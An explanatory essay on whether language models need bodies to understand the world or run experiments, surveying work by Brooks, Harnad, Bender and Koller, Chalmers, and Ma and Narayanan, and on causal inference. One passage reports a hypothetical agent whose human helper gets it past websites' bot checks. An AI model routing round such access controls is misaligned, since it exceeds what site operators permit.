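# Would a body help language models understand the world and run experiments?

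## What the question asks

Artificial intelligence researchers have long disputed whether a machine needs a body to think, and the success of language models has revived the dispute. Some argue that a system built on a language model will not properly understand the physical world, or will not be able to investigate it, until it can see, touch and move things for itself. Others reply that a system without a body can do as well by operating laboratory instruments or telling people what to do.

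A language model is a neural network trained on a huge quantity of writing. Training repeatedly adjusts the network's internal numbers so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Developers then usually train the model further, on examples and ratings from people, so that it follows instructions. Many models also take images, sound or video as input (these are called multimodal models), and many can run programs or use a web browser. Still, most of their training data is a record made by people, and the models have had no physical contact with the world it describes.

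David Silver and Richard Sutton (2025) point out in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* that animals use the same muscles and senses to deal with their surroundings and to communicate with each other. A language model has no senses of its own and cannot move, and it has mostly been limited to taking in and producing text. During the main part of its training, it also has no control over what it observes next. A toddler curious about what is under a cup can lift the cup, while a model in training gets whatever document comes next. Silver and Sutton note that this last limit has begun to loosen in the digital world, because newer systems run code, receive the result and operate a computer through the same screen a person would use. The limit is harder to overcome in the physical world.

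### The terms

Embodiment means that an agent controls sensors and actuators (parts that move or change things) in the physical world. A warehouse robot that finds a box with its camera and steers its arm to lift it is embodied. Virtual embodiment is the same thing inside a simulation, such as when a program steers a humanoid figure around a game world and receives the view from the figure's eyes.

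Authors define "embodiment" differently, so two of them can disagree about it while agreeing about everything else. *6G Communication Networks Enabling Embodied Agents* (2026) includes only physical carriers, such as industrial arms and unmanned vehicles, and excludes machines that only repeat a fixed programme. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, define the word as spatial presence in the physical world, though their introduction also mentions virtual embodiment. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), a group at Meta, use the broadest definition of the three in *Embodied AI Agents*. They count on-screen avatars and smart glasses as embodied, but not agents that live only on the web without a visual form. They argue that the glasses perceive what the wearer perceives and help the wearer act, so the agent is embodied from the user's point of view.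 By the definition above, though, glasses let a model see and hear but not act physically, because it depends on the wearer, who may decline to act.

Grounding is the connection between a symbol or internal representation and the thing in the world it stands for. The word "hot" is grounded for a cook who has burned a finger on a pan. In 1990, the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad used the term "symbol grounding problem" for the question of how symbols in a machine could get such a connection. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observes in *Steps Toward Super Intelligence I* (2018) that people do the grounding themselves when they use a search engine. They choose the words, read the results and decide which page fits, while the software manipulates symbols. A narrower term, sensorimotor knowledge, covers how things look, feel, sound, smell or taste, and how to move and handle them.

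The remaining terms concern experiments. An intervention means setting a variable to a chosen value to see what happens, rather than observing whatever value it already has. A gardener who waters one of two identical plants and leaves the other dry has intervened. The theory of causal inference defines this difference precisely. In a closed loop, a model proposes an experiment, receives the result and uses it to choose the next one. For example, a model might propose baking a sample at 200 degrees, learn that the sample cracked and propose 150 degrees for the next one. Tacit knowledge is skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully put into words, such as a technician's ability to tell from a glance through the microscope that a dish of cells is unhealthy.

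### Four questions in one

Arguments about giving language models bodies tend to mix up four questions. Is a body necessary for understanding the world? Is it useful for understanding the world? Is it necessary for running experiments? Is it useful for running them?

The claim that a body is necessary and the claim that it is useful call for different evidence. A single counterexample refutes a claim of necessity, so one well-run experiment directed by a model without a body would show that experiments of that sort do not require one. No number of such experiments would refute the claim that a body is useful, because a body might still have made the work faster, cheaper or more accurate. Testing that claim requires a comparison. Claims about understanding are harder to test, because people who disagree about what understanding is will also disagree about whether a given system is a counterexample.

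Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence does not require a body, though their argument suggests that a body would be useful. They define intelligence as having motivation, the ability to predict signals, a grasp of causality and the ability to learn from experience. They say that prediction does not need grounding, and that a digital environment with consistent rules can ground the other three, since an agent there can act, see what changes and learn which states are better. But they concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied form, because a rich and consistent simulated environment is hard to build. They also allow that physical intuition may require a body, but answer that intelligence does not require physical intuition. That answer is of limited help to a chemist, whose job depends partly on a feel for how liquids and glassware behave.

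Silver and Sutton argue that an agent will end up as an echo chamber for what people already believe unless it can form hypotheses, run experiments and revise its principles. An agent trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago might have explained a physical problem by spirits, and one trained on the thought of 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics. People got from each way of thinking to the next by experimenting and revising their ideas. Silver and Sutton's examples of a scientific agent at work are monitoring environmental sensors, operating a telescope remotely and controlling a robotic arm in a laboratory. Their argument supports giving agents contact with the world, but leaves open whether an agent acts through its own body, other equipment or people.

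### Three ways to act on the physical world

In any physical experiment, something has to move. The open question is how a language model gets it to move. Suppose a model has to find out whether a certain clear solution turns blue when heated.

The model could control a robot body. It would use pictures from the robot's camera to find the flask on the bench, grip it firmly without breaking it, set it on a hotplate and keep the camera pointed at the liquid. Engineers build such controllers partly by training a multimodal model further to output robot movements, which makes it a vision-language-action model. The model would have to handle every physical complication, such as glare on the glass or a cable in the way. But it could also choose what to look at, and if the liquid started to spit, it could see this and respond with the arm.

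The model could instead operate instruments through software. For example, it could write a short program that sets a heating block to 60 degrees and then reads a spectrophotometer, which measures how much light of each colour passes through a sample. A blue solution absorbs orange light, so a drop in the orange reading as the temperature rises would suggest that the liquid has turned blue. The model doesn't need to grip a flask, but someone has to buy and connect the devices and load the sample, and the model receives only their measurements. If the liquid turned cloudy instead, less orange light would also get through, and a model that read only that wavelength would wrongly conclude that the liquid had turned blue. Self-driving laboratories take this approach furthest, with machines carrying out the experiments and software choosing the next ones.

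The easiest arrangement to set up is for a person to carry out the model's instructions. The model outputs an instruction (heat 20 millilitres to 60 degrees, keep a second tube at room temperature, report the colour of both), and someone at a bench follows it and types back the answer or sends a photograph. The person contributes hands, eyes and a good deal of tacit knowledge, but works at human speed, makes mistakes and may not think to mention that the solution smelled odd. Smart glasses would partly solve the last problem by sending the model the view from the bench directly, and Fung and colleagues list help for experimental scientists in the laboratory among the uses of wearable agents. To measure how much a model's guidance helps, researchers run an uplift trial, which compares how people perform a task with and without access to the model.

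When a person does the work, it can be hard to say whose experiment it is. Ma and Narayanan avoid this problem by imagining a language model that works on the internet with a cooperative human who acts on its behalf but follows only direct instructions, so every idea has to come from the model. Real assistants are rarely so passive. If a chemist saves an experiment by quietly replacing the model's unsuitable solvent, an observer who looks only at the result will credit the model with knowledge it did not have.

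When a model relies on a person to test its proposals, the person may give an opinion instead of running the test. Silver and Sutton distinguish an expert's prior judgement of an agent's proposal from a report of what happened when someone tried it, such as a user saying whether a cake was tasty after eating it. A chemist who replies "that will probably go blue" only adds to the many human opinions the model already has. If the chemist heats the tube and reports that the solution stayed clear, the model has learned something from the solution, even though a person relayed the result.

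The claim that experiments need a body is worth debating if "body" means a general-purpose one, whose movements the model itself directs from moment to moment and which it can use for tasks that no engineer set up in advance. Read literally, the definition also covers a model that controls a heating block, which is an actuator, and a spectrophotometer, which is a sensor. A laboratory arm that a model moves by software is a borderline case. But if any controllable device counts as a body, the claim means little more than that experiments need equipment, which nobody disputes.

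### Turing's choice and Brooks's robots

Alan Turing distinguished machines with bodies from machines without them in 1948, in *Intelligent Machinery*, a paper first published in 1970. According to Brooks's 2011 essay *Alan Turing on Embodied Intelligence*, Turing proposed to take a man as a whole and replace each part with machinery: television cameras, microphones, loudspeakers, wheels and "handling servo-mechanisms", all controlled remotely by an immense computer. Turing thought this was probably the "sure" way to produce a thinking machine, but he set it aside as too slow and impractical. He preferred to see what a "brain" could do "more or less without a body", and suggested chess and other games, language learning, translation, cryptography and mathematics.

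Turing's reason was an engineering one. He did not argue that bodies are irrelevant to thought, and he called the robot a sure route without saying it was the only one. He had doubts about one item on his list, learning languages. *Intelligence Without Reason* (Brooks, 1991) quotes him as writing that it seemed to depend "rather too much on sense organs and locomotion" to be feasible. Language models have since become fluent without either. This counts against his doubt if the test is fluency, but settles less if the test is knowing what the words refer to.

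For decades, most artificial intelligence research did without bodies, and even the early robots relied mainly on an internal model. They sensed the scene, built a geometric description of it and planned within that description before moving. The Cart, a robot at Stanford in 1979, took about fifteen minutes to travel one metre and made errors when shadows shifted in the meantime. According to MIT Technology Review's profile *Rodney Brooks* (2019), Brooks, newly on the faculty at MIT, thought of a different approach in December 1984 while at his in-laws' home in Thailand. Insects get around well with very few neurons. He reasoned that evolution must have begun with simple links from perception to action, and that a robot could begin there too.

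The machines that followed had no central model of their surroundings. Brooks's slogan for this approach was that the world is its own best model. *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes the first of these robots, Allen, as a stack of three layers. The lowest treated every sonar echo as a repelling force and moved the robot according to the sum of those forces. The second made the robot wander in a random direction every ten seconds or so, and the third made it head for distant places, while the lowest layer kept it away from obstacles. A later robot, Herbert, roamed offices and took empty soda cans from people's desks. Its modules exchanged no messages. The can-finder lined the robot up with a can, the arm started moving when the wheels stopped, and the hand closed when something broke an infrared beam between its fingers. Herbert would therefore also take a can that a person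 handed to it.

He concluded from it that an intelligent system must have its representations grounded in the physical world, which he called the physical grounding hypothesis. He based this partly on the timing of evolution. Single cells appeared roughly 3.5 billion years ago and writing less than 5,000 years ago, which suggested to Brooks that language and reasoning are fairly simple once a creature can move about and sense its surroundings. He considered the alternative, that symbols were the key invention and engineers could start from them, but rejected it because the symbol-based robots of the time performed worse. Language models have since acquired language and expert knowledge first and movement only later, so whatever they understand, evolution's order was not the only possible one.

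Brooks gives two reasons why a body is critical. The first is that with real sensors and motors, researchers can't assume away noise or slippage, and problems that looked trivial on paper become major hurdles. This is a strong argument that a body is useful. The second is that without ongoing participation in the world "there is no meaning for an agent" and everything is random symbols. Here Brooks is claiming that a body is necessary for understanding, which a robot that collects soda cans does not establish. Brooks himself called the success of his approach an empirical question.

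The programme did well in practice. By 2018 Brooks could credit it with more than 20 million robots in people's homes, most famously the Roomba vacuum cleaner, though he reported with some weariness that critics kept telling him they had been promised superintelligent robots. An early reply to the programme, *Intelligence without Robots*, argues that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research, even for someone who wants complete agents in real environments, because an operating system or a database is a real environment too. Software agents, or "softbots", cost less to build and experiment on, and researchers don't have to deal with the mechanics of perception and movement. The paper's example was a University of Washington program that worked inside the UNIX operating system, planned with incomplete information and acted before its plans were complete. A language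 model that runs commands on a computer today is recognisably the same sort of agent.

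## Arguments over whether meaning requires a body

Brooks claimed that an agent has no meanings, only random symbols, unless it takes part in the world. His robots could not show whether he was right, and philosophers, linguists and computer scientists have argued the point directly. In several of their arguments, the thing a text-trained system supposedly lacks is not a body.

### Harnad's dictionary

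In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Harnad (1990) imagines someone trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where each entry leads only to other entries. He thinks this would be difficult but possible for someone who already speaks another language. Scholars have deciphered ancient scripts in roughly this way, drawing on their first language and experience of the world. Harnad thinks someone with no first language could never learn what the words refer to, and that a computer program that only manipulates symbols is in the same position.

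He argues that such a program handles symbols purely by their shape, using rules that connect them only with other symbols. In his view, symbols connected only with each other, like the words in a book, have meaning only for readers who already understand them. He concludes that the program's symbols mean nothing to the program until something that is not a symbol connects them to the world.

Harnad proposed connecting words to the world through the senses. A system would first form copies of the shapes that objects cast on its sensors and use them to tell one horse from another. It would then filter these copies down to the features that horses share and donkeys lack, so that it could recognise a horse. The word "horse" would name that category. Once the system had learned some words this way, it could learn others by description. If it knew "horse" and "stripes", it could learn that a zebra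 is a horse with stripes without seeing a zebra.

If Harnad is right, a system needs some kind of sensing for some of its words, but his proposal doesn't require arms or legs. A camera on the wall of a stable could record the shapes of horses, and words learned by description would need no sensors.

It is also unclear whether the argument applies to language models. Harnad aimed it at programs that follow explicit rules. He did not count neural networks as symbol systems, and he suggested using them to learn what horses have in common. But a language model learns from words, and represents each one by a vector (a list of numbers) that training adjusts based on the contexts in which the word appears. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), the philosophers Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a model relating vectors only to other vectors has the same problem as a program relating symbols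 to symbols. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) also treats text as ungrounded.

Harnad also rejected the idea that engineers could build the symbol-manipulating part first and attach cameras later, because he thought picking out the objects was most of the problem. This objection has held up less well. Coelho Mollo and Millière cite a 2023 experiment in which a simple linear conversion of a vision model's representations into a language model's input was often enough to produce accurate captions. Picking out the objects was still the hard part, as Harnad would have expected, but the vision model did it separately from the language model.

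### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020) make a similar argument about language models in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding). They define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or bytes in a file, and meaning as a relation between form and something outside language. In slides for the University of Washington's *Neural language models* lecture, Bender writes meaning as a set of pairs, M ⊆ E × I, where E is the set of expressions and I is the set of communicative intents, or what speakers want to get across. Understanding an expression means recovering the intent behind it. Training text contains expressions but not intents, and a learner can't work out how the two sets pair up by studying only one. They conclude that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, however much text it gets.

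The slides give a hypothetical example in which engineers train a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never show it what any program does. They then give it a program and ask for the result of running it. Bender agrees that this would be unfair and focuses on the reason, which is that the training data left out what the code tells the machine to do.

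The octopus is the better-known illustration. Two English speakers live on separate islands and exchange messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable, learns the statistical patterns in the messages, and eventually starts answering one islander in the other's place. It can manage small talk. When the islander describes a home-made coconut catapult, "Cool idea! Great job!" might pass as a reply. Then a bear attacks the islander, who has only a stick and asks for advice. Bender and Koller think the octopus would fail here, because it has no experience of bears, sticks or anything else the words refer to. When they tested GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on a version of this request, one of its replies was "You're not going to get away with this!"

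Their specific predictions did badly. *To Dissect an Octopus*, a blog post about the dispute, quotes their argument that no pure language model could do simple arithmetic. It reports that the blogger Gwern Branwen got correct arithmetic from GPT-3, a larger text-trained model, and, with some effort, reasonable advice about bears. The post adds that the GPT-2 trial did not closely match the thought experiment. The octopus learned by listening to one islander and then had to imitate that islander, whereas GPT-2 had learned to continue web pages, and a web page that opens with a bear attack may well continue as an adventure story.

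None of this refutes the main claim, which is only that a system trained on form would fail *some* sufficiently sensitive test, because no finite number of successes can rule that out. Bender said during the discussion that the thought experiment was meant to show what the octopus's input lacks, and that fooling the islander was never really the point. This means GPT-3's performance doesn't count against the claim, but it also makes evidence about what models can do nearly irrelevant to it.

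People write in response to the world, so text carries information about it. The premise that text leaves out the world entirely is therefore the weaker one. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that narratives tend to present events in the order they happened, as in "Veni, vidi, vici". Programmers post code next to its output, and hikers write about bears and what they did when they met one. A learner with enough text gets many clues about how the world is organised. These clues don't establish the relation between words and the world by themselves, since a structure found in text might match many structures elsewhere, but they make "no way to learn" too strong a claim.

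Bender and Koller say a learner needs access to the outside world so that it can guess what speakers intend and test those guesses. Their evidence is that infants do not learn a language from television or radio alone, and that they build vocabulary faster when they and a caregiver more often attend to the same thing. This requirement also has little to do with bodies as such, since a model that discussed a live camera picture with a person would meet some of it without limbs.

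In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues sorted what a language system can learn from into five "world scopes", each wider than the one before: a limited set of texts, the written internet, perception, embodiment and social interaction. They argued that a system that learns only from text will miss much of what people rely on to understand each other. Ma and Narayanan summarise the position as saying that understanding language requires a body with several senses, but that the body can be virtual. The scopes are a good way to sort training data, but they do not show that each step depends on the one before it. Developers have trained chatbots on people's reactions to their answers, which is a limited kind of social interaction, without giving them bodies first.

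### Becoming intelligent and counting as intelligent

Paolo, Gonzalez-Billandon and Kégl (2024) argue in *A Call for Embodied AI* that a body is necessary for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that matches people across most tasks. In their view, an intelligent agent has to care about the truth, because otherwise it has no reason to correct its beliefs or look for new information. They think an agent comes to value truth by learning through action in a world where its continued existence is at stake. They conclude that AGI requires a different kind of agent from language models, which learn from fixed datasets and have nothing at stake. Such an agent may still contain a language model as one component.

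Paolo and colleagues add that only an agent that acts can learn affordances, the uses that objects offer a particular creature, as a chair offers a person a place to sit. They cite a 1963 experiment in which Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a carousel, where one kitten controlled the movement and the other rode passively. Both got the same visual input, but only the active kitten's vision developed normally. The experiment is good evidence that kittens need to control their own movement to learn to see normally. It is weaker evidence about machines, which might learn to see in another way, and it did not test reasoning. They also observe that every known intelligence has a body. This is weak evidence that intelligence requires a body, because every known intelligence also evolved, and few people conclude that engineers can't build an intelligence.

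The link between caring and having a body is the weakest part of the case. A Roomba has a body, but nobody thinks it cares whether its map is accurate. A program could also have something at stake without a body. Paolo and colleagues provide an example in social media recommendation systems, which they consider closer to embodiment than language models because such systems learn from interaction and survive only if they hold people's attention. They count anything as embodied if it perceives its environment, acts on it, learns and adapts, and another of their examples is a network router. By this definition, a language model that operated a computer and kept learning from the results would already count as embodied.

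Tan and Jaiswal (2023) also argue that general intelligence cannot emerge without embodiment, in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, a paper from a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. They say that language describes reality from one point of view and leaves most of it out. For example, someone who reads the caption "a person smiling" can only guess that the person is happy. They also say that even an abstract plan has to respect physical facts, such as the headroom on a route or the load a floor can bear, and that any explanation of why a banana is ripe enough to eat ultimately depends on people having eaten bananas of that colour.

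The banana example works against the claim that meaning requires a body. It shows that somebody has to have eaten bananas, not that every intelligent agent must. Most people know which mushrooms are deadly because others found out, and they fully understand the warning. The point about planning is stronger, because a planner that has never moved anything may not think to ask about the floor. But that is a reason to expect such a planner to make mistakes, and a checklist or site survey might catch them.

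Tan and Jaiswal also argue that, because no accepted test for general intelligence exists, a system will count as having it only when enough experts agree that it does. Neither superhuman chess nor high marks in professional exams produced that agreement. They conclude that most discerning researchers will remain unconvinced until a system has successfully operated a robot in uncontrolled surroundings for a long time. This forecast about researchers' opinions could be correct even if bodies contribute nothing to intelligence. Part of their evidence was that models in 2023 invented facts and did poorly on tests of common sense, but those failures are weak evidence about the limits of current models.

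A system may need a body to do physical work without needing one to become intelligent. Suppose that engineers train a model entirely on text and recordings, then connect it to a robot that proves to be a competent plumber. The system would satisfy anyone who requires general intelligence to include physical work, yet it would have become intelligent without a body. If the robot then broke, the system would no longer be generally intelligent on that strict definition, even though the model was unchanged. People would not say that a surgeon stops being intelligent when she loses the use of her hands. She can no longer operate, but she can still decide what operation a patient needs and direct a colleague who performs it.

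### Which kind of grounding matters

Coelho Mollo and Millière think much of the dispute comes from using the word "grounding" for five different things. *Referential* grounding connects a representation to the thing it is about, as "Paris" is connected to the city. *Sensorimotor* grounding connects a word to sensory and motor representations, such as the sight of a football pitch and the movement of kicking. *Relational* grounding connects words to each other, such as "bachelor" to "unmarried". *Communicative* grounding is two speakers checking that they mean the same thing, and *epistemic* grounding connects words to entries in a store of facts.

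They argue that only the referential kind solves Harnad's problem. The others connect one representation to another, which leaves open what the second one is about. This applies to Harnad's own solution too, because a stored image of a horse is another internal state and needs a connection to horses just as the word does.

Coelho Mollo and Millière illustrate this with the sensorigraph, an imaginary brain implant that records everything a person sees, hears, feels and does from birth. Engineers collect the recordings of millions of people and train a network to predict the next few seconds of a life from the seconds before. The network would link the word "football" to many sights, sounds and kicks. But it would never have seen or kicked a ball itself. It would only have processed recordings of other people doing so, just as a language model has only processed text. They grant that the recordings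 would contain far more information about the world than text does, and that the network might well talk more sensibly than a language model. So the thought experiment suggests that sensory data is useful, but that reference doesn't require it.

They take their account of reference from philosophical theories of how brain states come to be about things, and it has two requirements. First, the state must carry information about the thing because of a causal link. A language model's links run through people. For example, someone handled enriched uranium and wrote about it, and the text reached the model. Most people's thoughts about uranium depend on the same sort of chain, and they are still about uranium. Second, the system must have a history of learning or selection that gives the state a function, so that the state can be wrong. Neurons in the visual cortex evolved to detect edges, so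 a neuron that fires when no edge is present is in error.

Predicting the next word does not obviously meet the second requirement, because a prediction is correct if it matches the text, whether or not the text is true. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that a later stage of training does meet it. In that stage, people who have been told to prefer truthful answers rank the model's answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. They argue that this gives the model the function of stating facts correctly, so that a false statement misrepresents the world instead of merely being a bad prediction. Worked examples in a prompt might also give some models such a function temporarily. They conclude that a body is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, and they explicitly do not claim that the models understand anything.

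The step from rankings to facts can be challenged. The people ranking a model's answers often can't check them, so they reward what they believe. One could therefore say that training gives the model the function of pleasing those people rather than telling the truth. Coelho Mollo and Millière could reply that a model can have the function of telling the truth and still often be wrong, just as a deer's alarm response can have the function of detecting wolves even if the deer bolts at every rustle and there is usually no wolf. But the deer's ancestors lived or died according to whether a wolf was there, whereas the model is rewarded according to what people believe. Silver and Sutton's distinction between an expert's judgement and a report of what happened applies here too. If training rewards a model for code that runs, or for a prediction that a measurement then confirms, the facts determine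 the reward and the challenge is much weaker. Such training requires access to results, which instruments or people can supply.

### Thought without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2024) challenges a broader version of the argument, in which language models lack genuine thought because they lack senses and genuine thought requires senses. He notes that text input might count as a sense of some kind, but he mainly disputes the claim that thought requires senses at all.

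Chalmers asks whether there could be a "pure thinker", a being that thinks but has never had the capacity to sense. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna described an early version of the idea, a floating man whom God creates fully formed in mid-air, unable to see and with his limbs held apart so that they touch nothing. Avicenna held that the man would still affirm his own existence. The floating man has senses but isn't using them, so Chalmers instead imagines a computer system that has never had any and thinks about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and proves that there are infinitely many primes. This scenario seems coherent, and Chalmers holds that what people can coherently conceive is possible unless something specific rules it out.

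He then looks for something that would rule it out. Some psychologists hold that all concepts are partly sensory, and some theorists of embodiment hold that all thinking involves the body or its movements. Chalmers argues that the evidence supports only the weaker claims that *some* concepts are partly sensory and *some* thinking involves the body. The concept "red" plausibly has a sensory component, while "two" plausibly does not. Even if every human concept turned out to be sensory, machines might differ.

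A pure thinker could have concepts of logic, number, cause and itself, and could even frame abstract scientific hypotheses about laws relating unnamed quantities. It could not fully grasp "red", "loud" or "painful", and perhaps not "walking" or "dancing" either. If it received enough sentences about Barack Obama or water, it could come to think about them, because other people's words would link it to them. But it would still be like Mary, a scientist in a well-known thought experiment who knows every physical fact about colour but has lived her whole life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly without knowing what red looks like.

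Chalmers acknowledges that these arguments are quick and far from conclusive. Conceiving of a mind is an easy way to show that one is possible, but it doesn't show how to build one. He also thinks it very likely that a human born without any senses would never learn to think. He argues that a lack of senses doesn't prove that language models don't think, without claiming that they do. This modest conclusion is enough to defeat the claim that every kind of understanding requires a body, but not the claim that sensory and bodily concepts require one. Researchers can measure how much language models know about these concepts without having senses.

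Chalmers also asks whether senses would improve thinking that does not strictly need them. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on standardised exams with and without image input, and the scores were mostly equal or close. Chalmers argues that a powerful model should gain nothing on text tasks from images if it could have had the same information as text. This is plausible, but the condition would not hold in a laboratory, because nobody has written down most of what an experienced technician sees and feels at the bench.

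### An agent with a helper

Ma and Narayanan base their argument that a body is unnecessary on four properties that they take to make up intelligence. They drew these properties from five published definitions and argue for each in turn.

*Motivation* requires an agent to rank some states above others, which a pure predictor of symbols does not do. Some biologists and neuroscientists trace motivation to a living body's need to survive. Ma and Narayanan reply that survival is one hard, long-running goal among many, and that a sufficiently complex goal in a digital environment could also motivate an agent. For *prediction*, they point to language models that pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by conversation. For *causal understanding*, they rely on the agent's ability to act in a digital environment and see what changes. The formal theory of intervention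 makes this requirement more precise. *Learning from experience* requires a way to value outcomes and a way to improve them, and programs have used both to reach superhuman strength at chess and Go.

Ma and Narayanan then describe one possible version of such an agent. A language model runs on a server, keeps notes in files, writes its own tools and browses the internet, helped by the cooperative human. Its task is to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It looks for work it can sell, such as fixing code or processing data, or it builds small software products and charges for access. The human transfers money, proves to websites that a person is present and gets past the checks that block bots. The agent tracks which methods earn the most and does more of those. Ma and Narayanan claim that, if implemented optimally, it could complete arbitrarily complex tasks about as well as the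 human could.

The example is convincing for online work, where the human contributes little besides a legal identity. At a laboratory bench, the human would contribute much more. The helper follows only direct instructions, which leave out tacit knowledge. An agent that says "resuspend the cells gently" is relying on the helper to know what "gently" means. If the helper has that skill, the agent depends on a trained human body. Otherwise, the experiment may fail for reasons the agent can't see.

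Their two concessions concern this kind of case. The first is that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in embodied form, which they attribute to practical limits rather than theoretical ones. The second is about physical intuition, and they concede more in their appendix than in their main text. They cite systems that learned about gravity from images alone, and argue that with enough data and computing power a model could learn physical intuition in general. But they describe this as extremely inefficient compared with having a body, and allow that bodily experience "may be the only tractable way" to do it. If so, a body is close to necessary in practice for learning physical intuition, even though a model could in principle learn it without one.

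Ma and Narayanan also answer the objection that digital signals are too coarse to capture reality. Engineers can reconstruct a continuous signal from separate samples if they take them at least twice as fast as the signal's highest frequency, and human eyes and ears also have limits. This answers the objection about coarseness, but sampling still requires a sensor in the right place. For example, a system can't record the feel of a sticking pipette plunger unless someone has installed a sensor to detect it.

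They acknowledge that other definitions could lead to other conclusions, and their conclusions do depend heavily on the definitions they chose. The money-making agent has no body by their definition of embodiment but has one by the broader definition of Paolo and colleagues, so they and Paolo's group could agree on every fact and still reach opposite conclusions. Their definition of intelligence matters more. They treat intelligence as mastery of one's own environment, so an agent that operates on the internet doesn't need physical intuition. But one of the five definitions they started from includes achieving goals "in a wide range of environments", and an agent would need physical intuition if that range includes kitchens and laboratories.

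Ma and Narayanan consider a symbol grounded when it has a consistent, causal connection to something outside the symbols, and they say a digital environment can provide one. That connection extends only to things the environment contains. An agent could learn what "delete" does by deleting files, while everything it knew about flasks would still come from what people had written.

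## What acting adds to observing, and whether someone else can act

Complete and accurate written records about flasks can still mislead a reader about whether to shake one. Suppose half of a laboratory's technicians are skilled. Skilled technicians shake the flask 80% of the time, and the others 20%. Shaking doesn't change the chance of a high yield, which is 90% for skilled technicians and 30% for the others.

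Take 200 flasks from the records, 100 from each group of technicians. Skilled technicians shook 80 of theirs, and the others shook 20. Of the 100 shaken flasks, 78 gave a high yield (72 from skilled technicians and 6 from the others). Of the 100 unshaken flasks, 42 did (18 from skilled technicians and 24 from the others). Someone who sees 78% against 42% in the records may well recommend that everyone shake their flasks.

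Choosing at random which flasks to shake would expose the mistake. If someone tosses a coin for every flask, and the technicians shake only the flasks that get heads, then skilled technicians will handle about half of the shaken flasks and half of the unshaken ones. Both sets will give a high yield 60% of the time, which shows that shaking doesn't affect the yield.

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, use the standard notation for this difference. P(Y | X) is the probability of Y among cases where X happened to have a certain value, and P(Y | do(X)) is the probability of Y when something forces X to have that value. If s stands for the technician's level of skill, and each sum runs over both levels, then:

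P(Y | X) = Σ P(Y | X, s) × P(s | X)

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ P(Y | X, s) × P(s)

The two formulas differ only in the last term. Skilled technicians handled 80% of the flasks that people chose to shake, so the first formula gives 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. When a coin flip decides which flasks are shaken, skill doesn't affect the choice and skilled technicians handle 50% of them, so the second gives 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.60.

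Observation would have been enough if the records had named the technicians. A reader could then have compared skilled technicians with each other and found 90% both with and without shaking. But this only works if somebody suspected that skill mattered and wrote it down, while the coin works even if nobody thought of skill.

### How many experiments it takes

Some causal questions can't be answered from observational data, even when the data include every variable. Suppose A affects B and B affects C. A and C will be correlated, and the correlation will vanish among cases with the same value of B. The same pattern appears if B affects both A and C. Someone who changes A directly can tell the two cases apart, because C will change only in the first.

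In *On the Number of Experiments Sufficient and in the Worst Case Necessary*, Eberhardt, Glymour and Scheines (2012) worked out how many experiments it takes to find every causal link among N variables. If each experiment randomises one variable, N − 1 experiments are enough, and in the worst case all of them are needed. If an experiment can randomise any number of variables independently, log₂(N) + 1 are enough. For 1,024 variables, that means 11 experiments instead of 1,023.

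Each experiment can test many pairs at once, so fewer experiments are needed. To find out how two variables are related, an experimenter can randomise one but not the other, which reveals any direct effect of the first on the second, and then observe both without randomising either, which reveals whether they are linked at all. Randomising half of the variables runs the first test on every pair with one variable in each half. The next experiment splits each half again, and after ten splits every pair among 1,024 variables has been separated at least once. The eleventh experiment is observation only. If the experimenter can randomise at most eight variables at a time, the formula gives 319 experiments.

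These figures depend on four assumptions: the variables have no unmeasured common causes, no effect feeds back on its own cause, the samples are unbiased, and each experiment has enough data to show the statistical relations without error. Few biologists could guarantee any of these. Still, the result suggests that it helps to be able to set many variables at once, which a pipetting machine or a roomful of technicians can do better than a robot with two arms.

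*Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* (Roy and Parbhoo, 2026) argues that the usual ways of training and prompting language models can't reliably separate causal structures that produce nearly identical statistics. It proposes that a model instead answer yes-or-no questions about what would change under an intervention, and that a separate program use the answers to update the probability of each structure. Because no one carries out the interventions, the model answers from the same correlations it started with. The method may help it reason about those correlations, but if they fit two structures equally well, its answer is a guess.

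### What a capable agent must have learned

Richens and Everitt prove that any agent that keeps making near-optimal decisions across a sufficiently large set of changes to its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of that environment. Habits that happen to work are not enough when conditions change that much. Their example is a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. She can't make random decisions to see what happens, so to keep judging correctly who is at risk, she has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce the symptoms.

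The proof relies on asking the agent what it would do under many different mixtures of changes, and noting the exact mixture at which its choice switches. These switching points determine the environment's probabilities, so anyone who knew all of the agent's choices could calculate the causal model from them. The further the agent's decisions fall short of the best ones, the less accurate the recovered model is, and it may miss weak causal links. The theorem has a demanding condition, which is that the agent must cope with changes to every relevant variable. It covers only decisions that don't affect the environment, such as diagnoses, though Richens and Everitt expect it to extend to others.

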